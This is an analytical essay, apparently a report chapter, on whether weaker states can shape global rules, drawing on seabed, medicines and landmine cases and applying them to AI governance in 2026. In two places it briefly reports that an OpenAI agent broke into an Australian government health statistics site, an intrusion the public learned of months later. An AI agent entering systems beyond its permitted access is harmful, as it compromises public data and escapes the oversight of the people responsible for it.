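Many of the earlier successes depended on a dominant actor agreeing, or at least not objecting strongly. Ireland's 1961 resolution on nuclear weapons needed American support, and Canada dropped its digital services tax under American pressure. Some scholars conclude that weaker states can secure meetings and influence wording, but that the great powers decide which rules have any effect.

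### The case that great powers decide

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, makes the best-known version of this argument in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). Common rules make trade easier, but governments have to bear the cost of changing their own laws. A government with a very large market can use access to it to push that cost onto others. Drezner therefore expects global regulation to work when the great powers agree on it and to fail when they don't. The type of success or failure depends on whether other states object:

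| | Great powers agree | Great powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Most other states go along | Harmonised standards: everyone adopts the same rules | Rival standards: each great power recruits followers |
| Many other states object | Club standards: a small group sets the rules and presses others to follow | Sham standards: governments sign a global agreement that nobody enforces |

Drezner accepts that small states and campaigners can affect the choice of forum and the wording, but thinks they seldom change the outcome. The many non-binding declarations on AI look a lot like sham standards.

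Drezner measures power by market size, so the EU counts as a great power alongside the US, and the Brussels effect supports his theory. The Doha Declaration on patents and medicines is harder to explain, and Drezner calls it a "semi-deviant" case.

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains why weaker states join arrangements they never wanted. Suppose a state has a payoff of 10 when there are no common rules. Two large economies then agree on rules, and trade and investment shift towards countries that accept them. The state's payoff is now 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins. It joins, although it would prefer the original 10, because the large economies have removed that option. Gruber calls their ability to do this "go-it-alone power".

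A long list of members doesn't show that an arrangement benefits them. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, has grown to 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Some may have joined mainly because they feared being left out.

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argue that powerful states benefit from having many narrow agreements instead of one strong institution. Separate forums make it harder for weak states to trade concessions across subjects or build lasting coalitions. Each forum also needs diplomats and experts, whom small foreign ministries lack. A powerful state can send people to every forum, and it can move an issue elsewhere if a forum becomes too responsive to the majority.

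*AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, recounts the history of UN talks on cybersecurity. Government experts first met in 2004 and agreed on 11 voluntary norms in 2015. After the next group deadlocked, the General Assembly created two parallel processes, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the US. In 2021, both processes reaffirmed the same 11 norms.

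AI diplomacy is at least as scattered. In the second half of 2026, a government that wanted to follow it needed people in Geneva, Shanghai, New York and Paris. But fragmentation also helps less dominant states. Norway, Finland and France could start their own initiatives because no central body had the authority to stop them.

### How industrial states rewrote the seabed rules

The rules for deep-sea mining are probably the sceptics' best historical case. Parts of the ocean floor are covered in nodules containing nickel, cobalt and other metals, and only a few rich countries could hope to mine them. In 1967 Malta's UN ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind.

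Developing countries had the votes to put an International Seabed Authority into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Authority would license mining, share the proceeds and have its own mining company, the Enterprise. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to four, with 17 abstentions. The US voted against, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

The US had already passed a law in 1980 that let American companies mine under national licences. Several other industrial states did the same, and some of them agreed to respect each other's claims. Almost all of the first 60 states to ratify the convention were developing countries, which had neither the money nor the technology to make the mining system work.

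In July 1994, a few months before the convention took effect, governments adopted a second agreement that overrides the original wherever the two conflict:

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise if the Enterprise couldn't buy it on the open market | No obligation to sell |
| Output | Limits to protect countries that mined the same metals on land | No limits, but rules against subsidies |
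| The Enterprise | Member states had to help fund its first mine | No duty to fund it, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Groups such as major metal consumers can block decisions, and the US gets a guaranteed seat if it joins |
| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could eventually change the mining system for everyone | No such power |

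This fits Gruber's theory quite well. The industrial states could plan to mine outside the convention, while the developing states needed them to run it. Metal prices had also fallen, so nobody was about to start mining, and many developing countries had lost faith in state-run industry. The industrial states had reasons to settle too. Mining companies needed secure legal rights to get bank loans, and navies wanted the convention's rules on passage through straits.

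Developing states kept the common-heritage principle, so no country can claim the deep seabed as its territory. They also kept the Authority, whose assembly gives each member one vote, and the system of reserved sites. Under that system, a company from an industrial state generally has to propose two areas of similar value, and the Authority sets one aside for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Germany, France, Japan and Britain joined the revised system within three years.

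These concessions have been useful. Small Pacific states have used the Authority to argue for a pause in seabed mining, and almost 40 countries supported a pause by mid-2025. Nauru instead sponsored a Canadian-owned company that wants to mine reserved sites. But the US never ratified the convention, and in April 2025 Trump told officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. The company's American subsidiary applied for one within days.

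### Open refusal at the UN

The US has rejected global rules on AI just as openly. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump said that the US totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres had spoken earlier that day, asking the leading AI countries to share information about new safety risks and calling for a multilateral framework to manage them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that September's debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

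The next day, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that a prosperous future "will not be secured by a global regulator", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios supported international dialogue as long as it did not drift towards global governance. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting produced no agreement.

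The US can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. The General Assembly could still set up the institution that Norway and Finland proposed, but the institution's inspectors couldn't enter an American lab without permission.

Kratsios also argued that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. This is a reasonable criticism of many governments, but it is also a reason to give them access to independent evaluations, which the Norwegian–Finnish Call requested.

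### Dealing with China alone

Two days after his speech, Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, and they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

After a second meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

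*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, compares the incident channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both sides knew at the time what a nuclear incident looked like, but the US and China have not said what kind of AI incident would justify a call.

The channel also has no announced role for third countries, although they can be the victims. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics site in June. A channel between only the United States and China would not have warned Australia about it.

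García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, concludes that neither the US nor China intends to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, is not part of the conversation. Excluded states can still benefit from talks between the two, because everyone gains if they avoid a war over a misunderstood incident. Guterres had himself asked for US–China talks like those between the Cold War superpowers, according to *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard. But other states lose if the two governments treat their private talks as a substitute for wider rules.

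In Drezner's terms, the US-China talks could be the start of a great-power agreement that others later have to accept, but so far they have produced little to accept. After the September summit, Trump said the US was ahead and did not want to open up its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### Diluting the Council of Europe's convention

A dominant actor can also join negotiations and weaken the result. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The US, Canada, Japan, Israel and several other non-members helped negotiate it.

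An early draft of the treaty, from January 2023, applied to AI systems whether public or private actors were responsible for them. The US wanted to limit the treaty to public bodies and let each state decide whether to include companies. Britain, Canada and some other governments took a similar view, while the European Commission wanted companies covered.

The final text requires governments to apply the treaty's rules to their own agencies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. A government that regulates AI companies and one that mostly relies on guidance can therefore both comply.

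The compromise kept the US in the talks, and the Biden administration signed the treaty the day it opened for signature, but the US has not ratified it. The other negotiators gave up a uniform rule for companies without getting a binding American commitment in return. At the 1997 landmine talks, by contrast, the other states refused the changes the US wanted and accepted that it would leave.

The loss mattered less to people in the EU, whose AI Act already covers companies, than to people in countries without such a law. Like the US, European states asked for exceptions. They wanted to protect their freedom to use AI for national security, and the treaty largely exempts those activities and leaves out national defence altogether.

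### Offering technology instead of a vote

Peripheral states have asked for a share of AI technology and a say in decisions about it. The United States and China can offer them technology without giving up much control over those decisions.

At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios said the US totally rejected global governance of AI, and in the same session told countries worried about their independence that "America wants to help", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology, and advised countries not to wait until they could build everything themselves. By this definition, a country can be sovereign without any influence over how developers build or test the models it buys.

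The United States offered other countries a US Tech Corps of volunteer experts to help them use AI in public services, and new funding through the World Bank and American export and development banks, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. At the summit, India signed the Pax Silica declaration and a partnership in which the two countries promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship". That wording favours light regulation, so the United States was promoting its view of the rules alongside its help.

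China makes similar offers. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization now has 37 members, mostly developing countries, and uses the slogan "AI for All". An article in the state-run Global Times, *What can China-US cooperation contribute*, says smaller countries need more advanced technical support and warns that overly strict regional rules could make it hard for them to take part in global AI development. Like the American offer, the article links access to technology with restraint in regulating it.

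Governments put help with skills and infrastructure first in the consultations before the UN's Geneva Dialogue, so these offers may give many of them what they wanted most. The offers amount to co-optation only if the countries that accept them drop their other demands.

So far, many governments have not stayed quiet. In November, nine months after joining Pax Silica, India voted for Russia's AI resolution, which the US opposed. Australia and Singapore belong to Pax Silica but signed the Norwegian–Finnish Call, as did Kazakhstan, a member of China's organisation. But none of those texts was binding, so these governments risked little. The pressure to stay quiet could grow once their hospitals and ministries run on American or Chinese systems. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously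 dependent and that AI will make this worse.

### Does rivalry between the great powers help?

The great powers seldom form a single bloc, which is one reply to the sceptics. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation and more cross-border cooperation on AI while Kratsios rejected global rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. A coalition that wants a new institution could therefore seek Chinese support.

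China can easily give that support while the US refuses, because inspectors are unlikely to visit Chinese labs. China did not sign the Norwegian–Finnish Call either. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Their tone differed, but neither leader offered to limit his own country's AI development.

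The Council of Europe talks also divided two large powers, the EU and the US. The result let each side keep its own approach, much as Drezner would predict. In the seabed talks, Cold War rivalry did little to help developing countries, because the Soviet Union also wanted to mine the seabed and passed a national law like the American one.

Rivalry between the US and China helps smaller states more when the two powers are offering technology. The Tribune argues that competition for markets limits how far the US and China can collude and gives countries such as India some leverage. Days after signing a new Pax Silica declaration in November, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore discussed cooperation with Beijing on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. A country that both powers want as a customer can get better terms from each and more choice between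 their systems, but not necessarily any control over how those systems work.

### Companies that ask for outside rules

The leading AI companies do not always share their government's position. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that, at the Security Council meeting, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Smaller states could cite both statements against the claim that global rules would cripple the industry.

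Their support did not change the American position that day, and other companies have pushed the other way. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. He hoped it would lead to international standards. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says some Trump administration officials liked the idea. The proposal stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it. It is easier for a company to block a rule than to create one, at least when the president is already sceptical.

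Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals. The voluntary accord Trump announced days after the UN meeting partly supports this. Companies promised internal monitoring, outside auditors and independent board oversight. Foreign governments have no part in the accord.

Any government that joins the Council of Europe convention can choose to apply its obligations to private companies in full. A simple test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's sincerity is whether they publicly ask the US and British governments to do so. The companies' support for technology exports is less surprising, since exports bring them customers. Seabed miners also wanted international rules to secure their rights, and in 1994 they got them without the duties that developing countries had wanted to attach.

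### What refusal costs

Refusal may also damage a great power's reputation and push its allies to organise without it. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the administration and its allies are isolated in wanting American AI to accelerate without government rules. At the Security Council, the British and French foreign ministers supported stronger public control of AI. According to Reporter.gr, when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, contacted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, about the frontier AI initiative, Carney replied within ten minutes that Canada would join. American indifference to the risks seems to have made the initiative easier to organise.

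It has been much harder to turn this irritation into pressure that Washington notices. Denmark signed the Norwegian–Finnish Call, and in the same week it signed a security deal that lets the US build two military bases in Greenland, which Trump had earlier threatened to take by force. Eight weeks after the UN speech, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore were among the countries that signed the new Pax Silica declaration. These governments can oppose the US on AI rules and still need it for defence or chips. The tariff threat over the Canada–EU alliance suggests what a more serious break could cost them.

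The technology offers are more ambiguous evidence. If refusing global rules had no downside, the US would have less reason to send volunteers and arrange loans for countries that want a say. But the US launched its AI export programme in July 2025, more than a year before the September confrontation, and selling American technology is profitable anyway. The US–China channel doesn't show that criticism worked either, because both governments have their own reasons to avoid an accident.

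The US faced almost no consequences for its demands in the Council of Europe talks. Campaigners directed much of their criticism at the weakened treaty, and other governments signed it. The seabed case suggests that consequences can take decades to appear. The US got most of the changes it wanted in 1994, but because it never joined, it can't vote in the Authority or sponsor a company there. Other countries may also not recognise a company's right to metal it mines under an American permit.

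## When influence from the margins succeeds or fails

The industrial states got the seabed rules rewritten in 1994, but in 2001 many of the same governments made concessions to developing countries on patents and medicines. Comparing cases can help explain such differences, if the comparison includes failures.

### Six cases compared

The table covers six conditions that could plausibly help a weaker side:

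- Narrow demand: the coalition asked for one clearly defined thing.
- Unity: its members held together when others offered separate deals or put pressure on them.
- Hard-to-replace asset: it could withhold something powerful states wanted, including its consent.
- Division: some powerful states supported the demand.
- Inside allies: campaigners, officials or voters in powerful countries pressed for it.
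- Observable compliance: outsiders could tell whether governments and companies kept their promises.

| | Medicines (2001) | Landmines (1997) | Nuclear ban (2017) | 1.5°C goal (2015) | Virus sharing (2011) | Seabed (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Hard-to-replace asset | Yes | No | No | Yes | Until 2009 | Partly |
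| Division | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inside allies | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Observable compliance | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Levels of influence reached | All four | All four | Agenda, text | Agenda, text, limited conduct | Agenda, text, conduct | Agenda, text |
| How long it lasted | 25 years, but some later trade deals are stricter | 29 years, but five members have left | 9 years so far | 11 years, but warming is near the limit | 15 years, untested in a pandemic | 12 years for the mining system; the common-heritage principle survives |

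These codes are judgements, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. Still, no single condition separates the successes from the failures. The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons both had a narrow demand and a united coalition, but only the landmine treaty seems to have affected the arsenals of states outside it. Indonesia had little support but still helped create a new framework for sharing flu viruses.

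How much powerful actors have to give up isn't in the table, but it may be a better guide to whether they change their conduct. Companies have paid about $23 million a year under the flu framework, which is a small sum for the drug industry. Most governments could give up landmines without changing their defence strategy, but no nuclear-armed state could give up its warheads without doing so. Commitments can also become harder to keep over time, as happened with the five countries that left the landmine treaty.

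Success also depends on whether the weaker side can use what it has won. After Doha, a government could issue a compulsory licence itself. The islands had leverage in Paris because the hosts needed their consent for an agreement, but they had much less once they had given it, and they couldn't cut other countries' emissions themselves.

### Which small states succeed in negotiations

Studies of routine negotiations provide a check on these famous cases. Diana Panke's *Small States in the European Union* (2010) covers 19 EU members with fewer votes than average in the Council of Ministers, where governments negotiate EU laws. Panke interviewed more than 100 national officials and measured how often each country used tactics such as arguing, bargaining, lobbying and building coalitions. She then used regression analysis to test whether the countries that used these tactics more often were also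 more successful.

Panke found that the most active small states shaped the content of policies significantly more often than the least active group. Frequent persuasion strongly improved a country's chances, while bargaining and some kinds of lobbying mattered less, which makes sense for countries with little to offer in return. Panke also examined negotiations on spirit drinks (mainly a dispute about vodka) and pesticides in detail, and concluded that small states do better when they concentrate their few experts on a few priorities.

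In the EU negotiations James Cross studied, by contrast, the countries that intervened most tended to succeed least (summarized in LSE, 2013). Governments may speak up because they are already losing, so the interventions may not cause the failure. The reverse problem could affect Panke's results, since governments may put more effort into negotiations they expect to win. Officials may also overrate the effect of their own work. Neither finding shows that a small state would get more simply by intervening more.

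The EU is also an unusually favourable place for small states. They deal with the same governments every week, and courts can enforce their agreements. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote, but participation is much less equal. Panke told uni'wissen (2013), the University of Freiburg's research magazine, that Britain and France have budgets thousands of times larger than microstates such as Kiribati. But Panke also found that small countries can act faster and more flexibly.

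Outside experts can make up for some of the missing staff, as campaign groups did for small island states in the climate talks. Corbett, Xu and Weller (2019) argue in *Norm entrepreneurship and diffusion ‘from below’ in international organisations* that the smallest states can benefit from their vulnerability if they present it competently. This is consistent with Panke's finding on persuasion and suggests that a government affected by AI needs people who can explain the harm in terms other negotiators understand.

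### Power over one issue

A country's overall strength can be a poor guide to its position in a particular negotiation. William Mark Habeeb's 1988 book on how weak states bargain with strong ones distinguishes aggregate power, meaning a country's total resources, from issue-specific power. Habeeb, in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation*, breaks the second kind down into three elements:

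- Alternatives: how many workable options each side has if it doesn't reach a deal.
- Commitment: how much each side wants a particular result.
- Control: how far each side can get that result without the other.

Alternatives are the outside options in the bargaining model of chokepoints. A government that is more committed than its opponent may hold out longer, but one that desperately needs an agreement will accept worse terms.

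Panama's negotiations with the United States over the canal illustrate all three. *The Panama Canal Negotiations*, by Habeeb and Zartman, covers the period from the riots in the Canal Zone in January 1964 to the signing of a new treaty in 1977. The US had far more aggregate power and ran the canal. But it would have struggled to protect the canal from a hostile population, which made refusing a deal less attractive. The canal also mattered more to Panama than to most Americans. The US agreed to hand it over by the end of 1999.

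Case studies like this can show how issue-specific power works, though not how often it outweighs aggregate power. The idea also has some statistical support. Heather McKibben, writing for LSE, argues that the context of a negotiation explains states' bargaining strategies better than their military and economic capabilities do. McKibben's examples include the US concession on medicines, made despite strong opposition from the American drug industry.

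Habeeb's distinction also applies to groups that aren't states. *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups* (Clements, 2018) uses it to examine more than 25 years of talks in which aid agencies sought access to civilians. The agencies had no weapons or territory, and their alternatives to a deal got worse as more people needed help. They sometimes improved their position by forming coalitions, winning support from third parties or finding another way to deliver aid, but these tactics could endanger their staff and the civilians they wanted to reach. Clements also thinks armed groups are unlikely to keep a deal they see as too favourable to the agencies. The same may be true of a major power that signs an agreement under pressure.

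### Why campaigns adopt some causes and ignore others

Many causes fail before any government considers them, because no influential organisation takes them up. *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, 2011) points out that campaigners have ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they have helped to ban. It contrasts landmines and blinding lasers, which international rules already restricted, with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, which had attracted little serious campaigning at the time. According to a summary in Duck of Minerva's *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks*, Carpenter's explanation is that the best-connected organisations in a network largely decide which causes the rest adopt.

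A few campaigners had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2004, but most disarmament groups paid no attention, according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. In 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. Within a month, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee of a new campaign, and 29 had signed up by mid-May 2013. This fits Carpenter's theory, but military drones had also become more familiar in those years, so Human Rights Watch may not have been the only cause.

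*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) used focus groups with people who worked on human security to find out how such organisations choose issues. Participants mentioned five kinds of influence: the people promoting an issue, the organisation considering it, the wider political context, the issue itself and relations within the network. When they assessed particular issues, they cited the last two much more consistently than the others.

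People in a focus group may be reluctant to mention their own careers. *Targeting lethal weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2019) finds that individual staff members play a crucial role by steering organisations towards issues that suit their expertise and ambitions. Staff careers and organisations' connections could both affect which issues are taken up. Several people who had worked against landmines and cluster munitions later campaigned against autonomous weapons, and their organisations were already well connected.

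A serious complaint from people harmed by AI may get nowhere if it doesn't interest a major organisation or fit its staff's skills. Data workers, for example, need an organisation that understands both labour law and AI. Causes that big organisations reject also leave few records, which makes it harder to study why campaigns fail.

### Did the weaker side make the difference?

Research on weak states over-represents famous successes, which can make common features of campaigns look like causes of success. Suppose 80 of 100 campaigns have united coalitions. Twenty campaigns succeed, and 16 of those are united. Someone who studied only the successes would find that 80% had united coalitions and might conclude that unity caused the success. But 80% of the failures (64 of 80) were united too, so unity made no difference.

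There is also a bias towards underestimating weaker states' influence. Snidal, Hale and colleagues (2024), in *The power of the "weak" and international organizations*, note that scholars often justify studying great powers by saying that they have the most influence, which risks assuming the answer. Weaker states can also use their power to block proposals. If a small country persuades others to drop a harmful proposal before it becomes public, nobody may count this as a success.

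It is better to study similar negotiations whether or not the weaker side did well. *When Do 'Weak' States Win?* (2014) does this for ten episodes of trade talks since the 1960s between European states and small developing countries in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific.

The six cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 64 ways. The conditions also affect each other. A narrow demand makes it easier to keep a coalition together and to explain the cause to voters abroad, so scoring cases by the number of conditions they meet would partly count the same advantage twice.

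The powerful state might also have done the same thing anyway. Long measures power as a change in probability, which helps show how much this matters. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of adopting a rule without outside pressure and a 75% chance with it. If it adopts the rule under pressure, the chance that the pressure made the difference is 15 ÷ 75, or 20%. If pressure instead raised the chance of adoption from 5% to 30%, adoption would be less likely, but if the government did adopt the rule, the chance that pressure made the difference would be 25 ÷ 30, or 83%. Both calculations assume that pressure never backfires.

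The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons may be closer to the first example, since both superpowers had their own reasons to want it. The 1.5°C goal is probably closer to the second, because several large emitters had shown no interest in a target stricter than 2°C.

Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly. They also need to distinguish a government that changed a policy from one that merely liked the result, a distinction Panke makes by separating effective negotiation from a simple match between a country's position and the outcome. Several kinds of evidence would help:

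- Earlier opposition: the powerful actor rejected the demand at first, and its reasons for doing so still applied when it gave way.
- A documented link: drafts, minutes or private messages connect the weaker side's proposal to the decision.
- A real sacrifice: the powerful actor gave up something it wanted to keep.
- A comparison: similar governments or companies that faced no such pressure behaved differently.

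Ireland's diplomatic papers provide the second kind of evidence for its 1961 resolution, though not for the whole treaty that followed. No AI case described so far has all four kinds. A convincing case might start with company records showing plans to release a model without independent testing. A foreign government would then demand tests, and the company would delay the release there to run them. It would release the same model untested in countries that hadn't demanded tests. If the company later tested the model everywhere, records linking that decision to the government's demand would show wider influence.

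### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI changes much faster than the subjects of most earlier campaigns. The islands pressed for a 1.5°C limit for seven years before Paris, while the hacking abilities that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 were available in a free model about five months later. This makes it harder to keep a demand narrow, because a limit on computing power or a list of dangerous abilities can soon be out of date, and harder for a coalition to stay united, because its members have to agree on each revision.

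Speed can strengthen a supplier's position until customers find a substitute. A company racing its rivals may lose more from a six-month chip shortage than it would in a slower industry. Time pressure also affects the weaker side, as it does the aid agencies in Clements' study. A government that needs AI for its hospitals may accept poor terms of access rather than wait for better ones.

Fast-moving events can create openings too, as the security incidents of summer 2026 did for Norway and Finland. But the two countries had the US government's full attention, which isn't always an advantage. Long cites research suggesting that Latin American states could influence the agenda while the US was focused elsewhere. Small states can't count on the US being distracted from AI, which it now treats as central to its economy and security.

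Private companies control the most capable models, so a united group of governments can win an agreement without changing what happens inside a lab. Aid agencies have a similar problem when armed groups' leaders don't control their fighters. In Bosnia in 1993, the leaders of the main armed groups signed a promise to let aid through, but the promise had little effect at the checkpoints, according to a study Clements cites. A small country's consent also gives it less leverage, because a company doesn't need that consent to train a model.

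Private control of AI gives outsiders more possible allies in powerful countries. Companies depend on engineers, investors and customers, who may disagree with the government or with each other. The companies are also divided, and some have asked for international rules that Washington opposes. Companies can act faster than governments, as X did when it restricted Grok's sexualised images. But a company can reverse a voluntary change just as quickly, so influence gained this way may not last without a law.

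AI companies can also use powerful models internally before releasing them or without releasing them at all. This weakens the leverage of governments that control access to a market, because the company isn't asking to sell the model there. It also makes compliance harder to observe and leaves fewer people able to give evidence. Inuit could have their food and breast milk tested for pollutants, but people can't complain about a model they don't know exists. The Australian public learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion only months after it happened.

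Secrecy makes allies inside powerful countries more valuable, especially employees who know about an unsafe model and legislators who can force companies to report incidents. Secrecy may also divide dominant actors, because the US government has its own reasons for wanting to know what American labs are doing. Smaller states could support US disclosure laws and ask for the non-sensitive results, though they would still depend on American officials to share them.

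Weak verification makes it harder for a coalition to stay united, because members can't be sure that others are keeping their promises. It also makes trusted third-country testing, such as Tran describes, more important. A testing institute that both Washington and Beijing relied on would be hard to replace.

Some rules are much easier to check than others. A regulator can test a nudification ban by uploading a picture to an app, and a campaign group can repeat the test without the company's help. Outsiders cannot test limits on how a company trains AI models or uses them internally this way.
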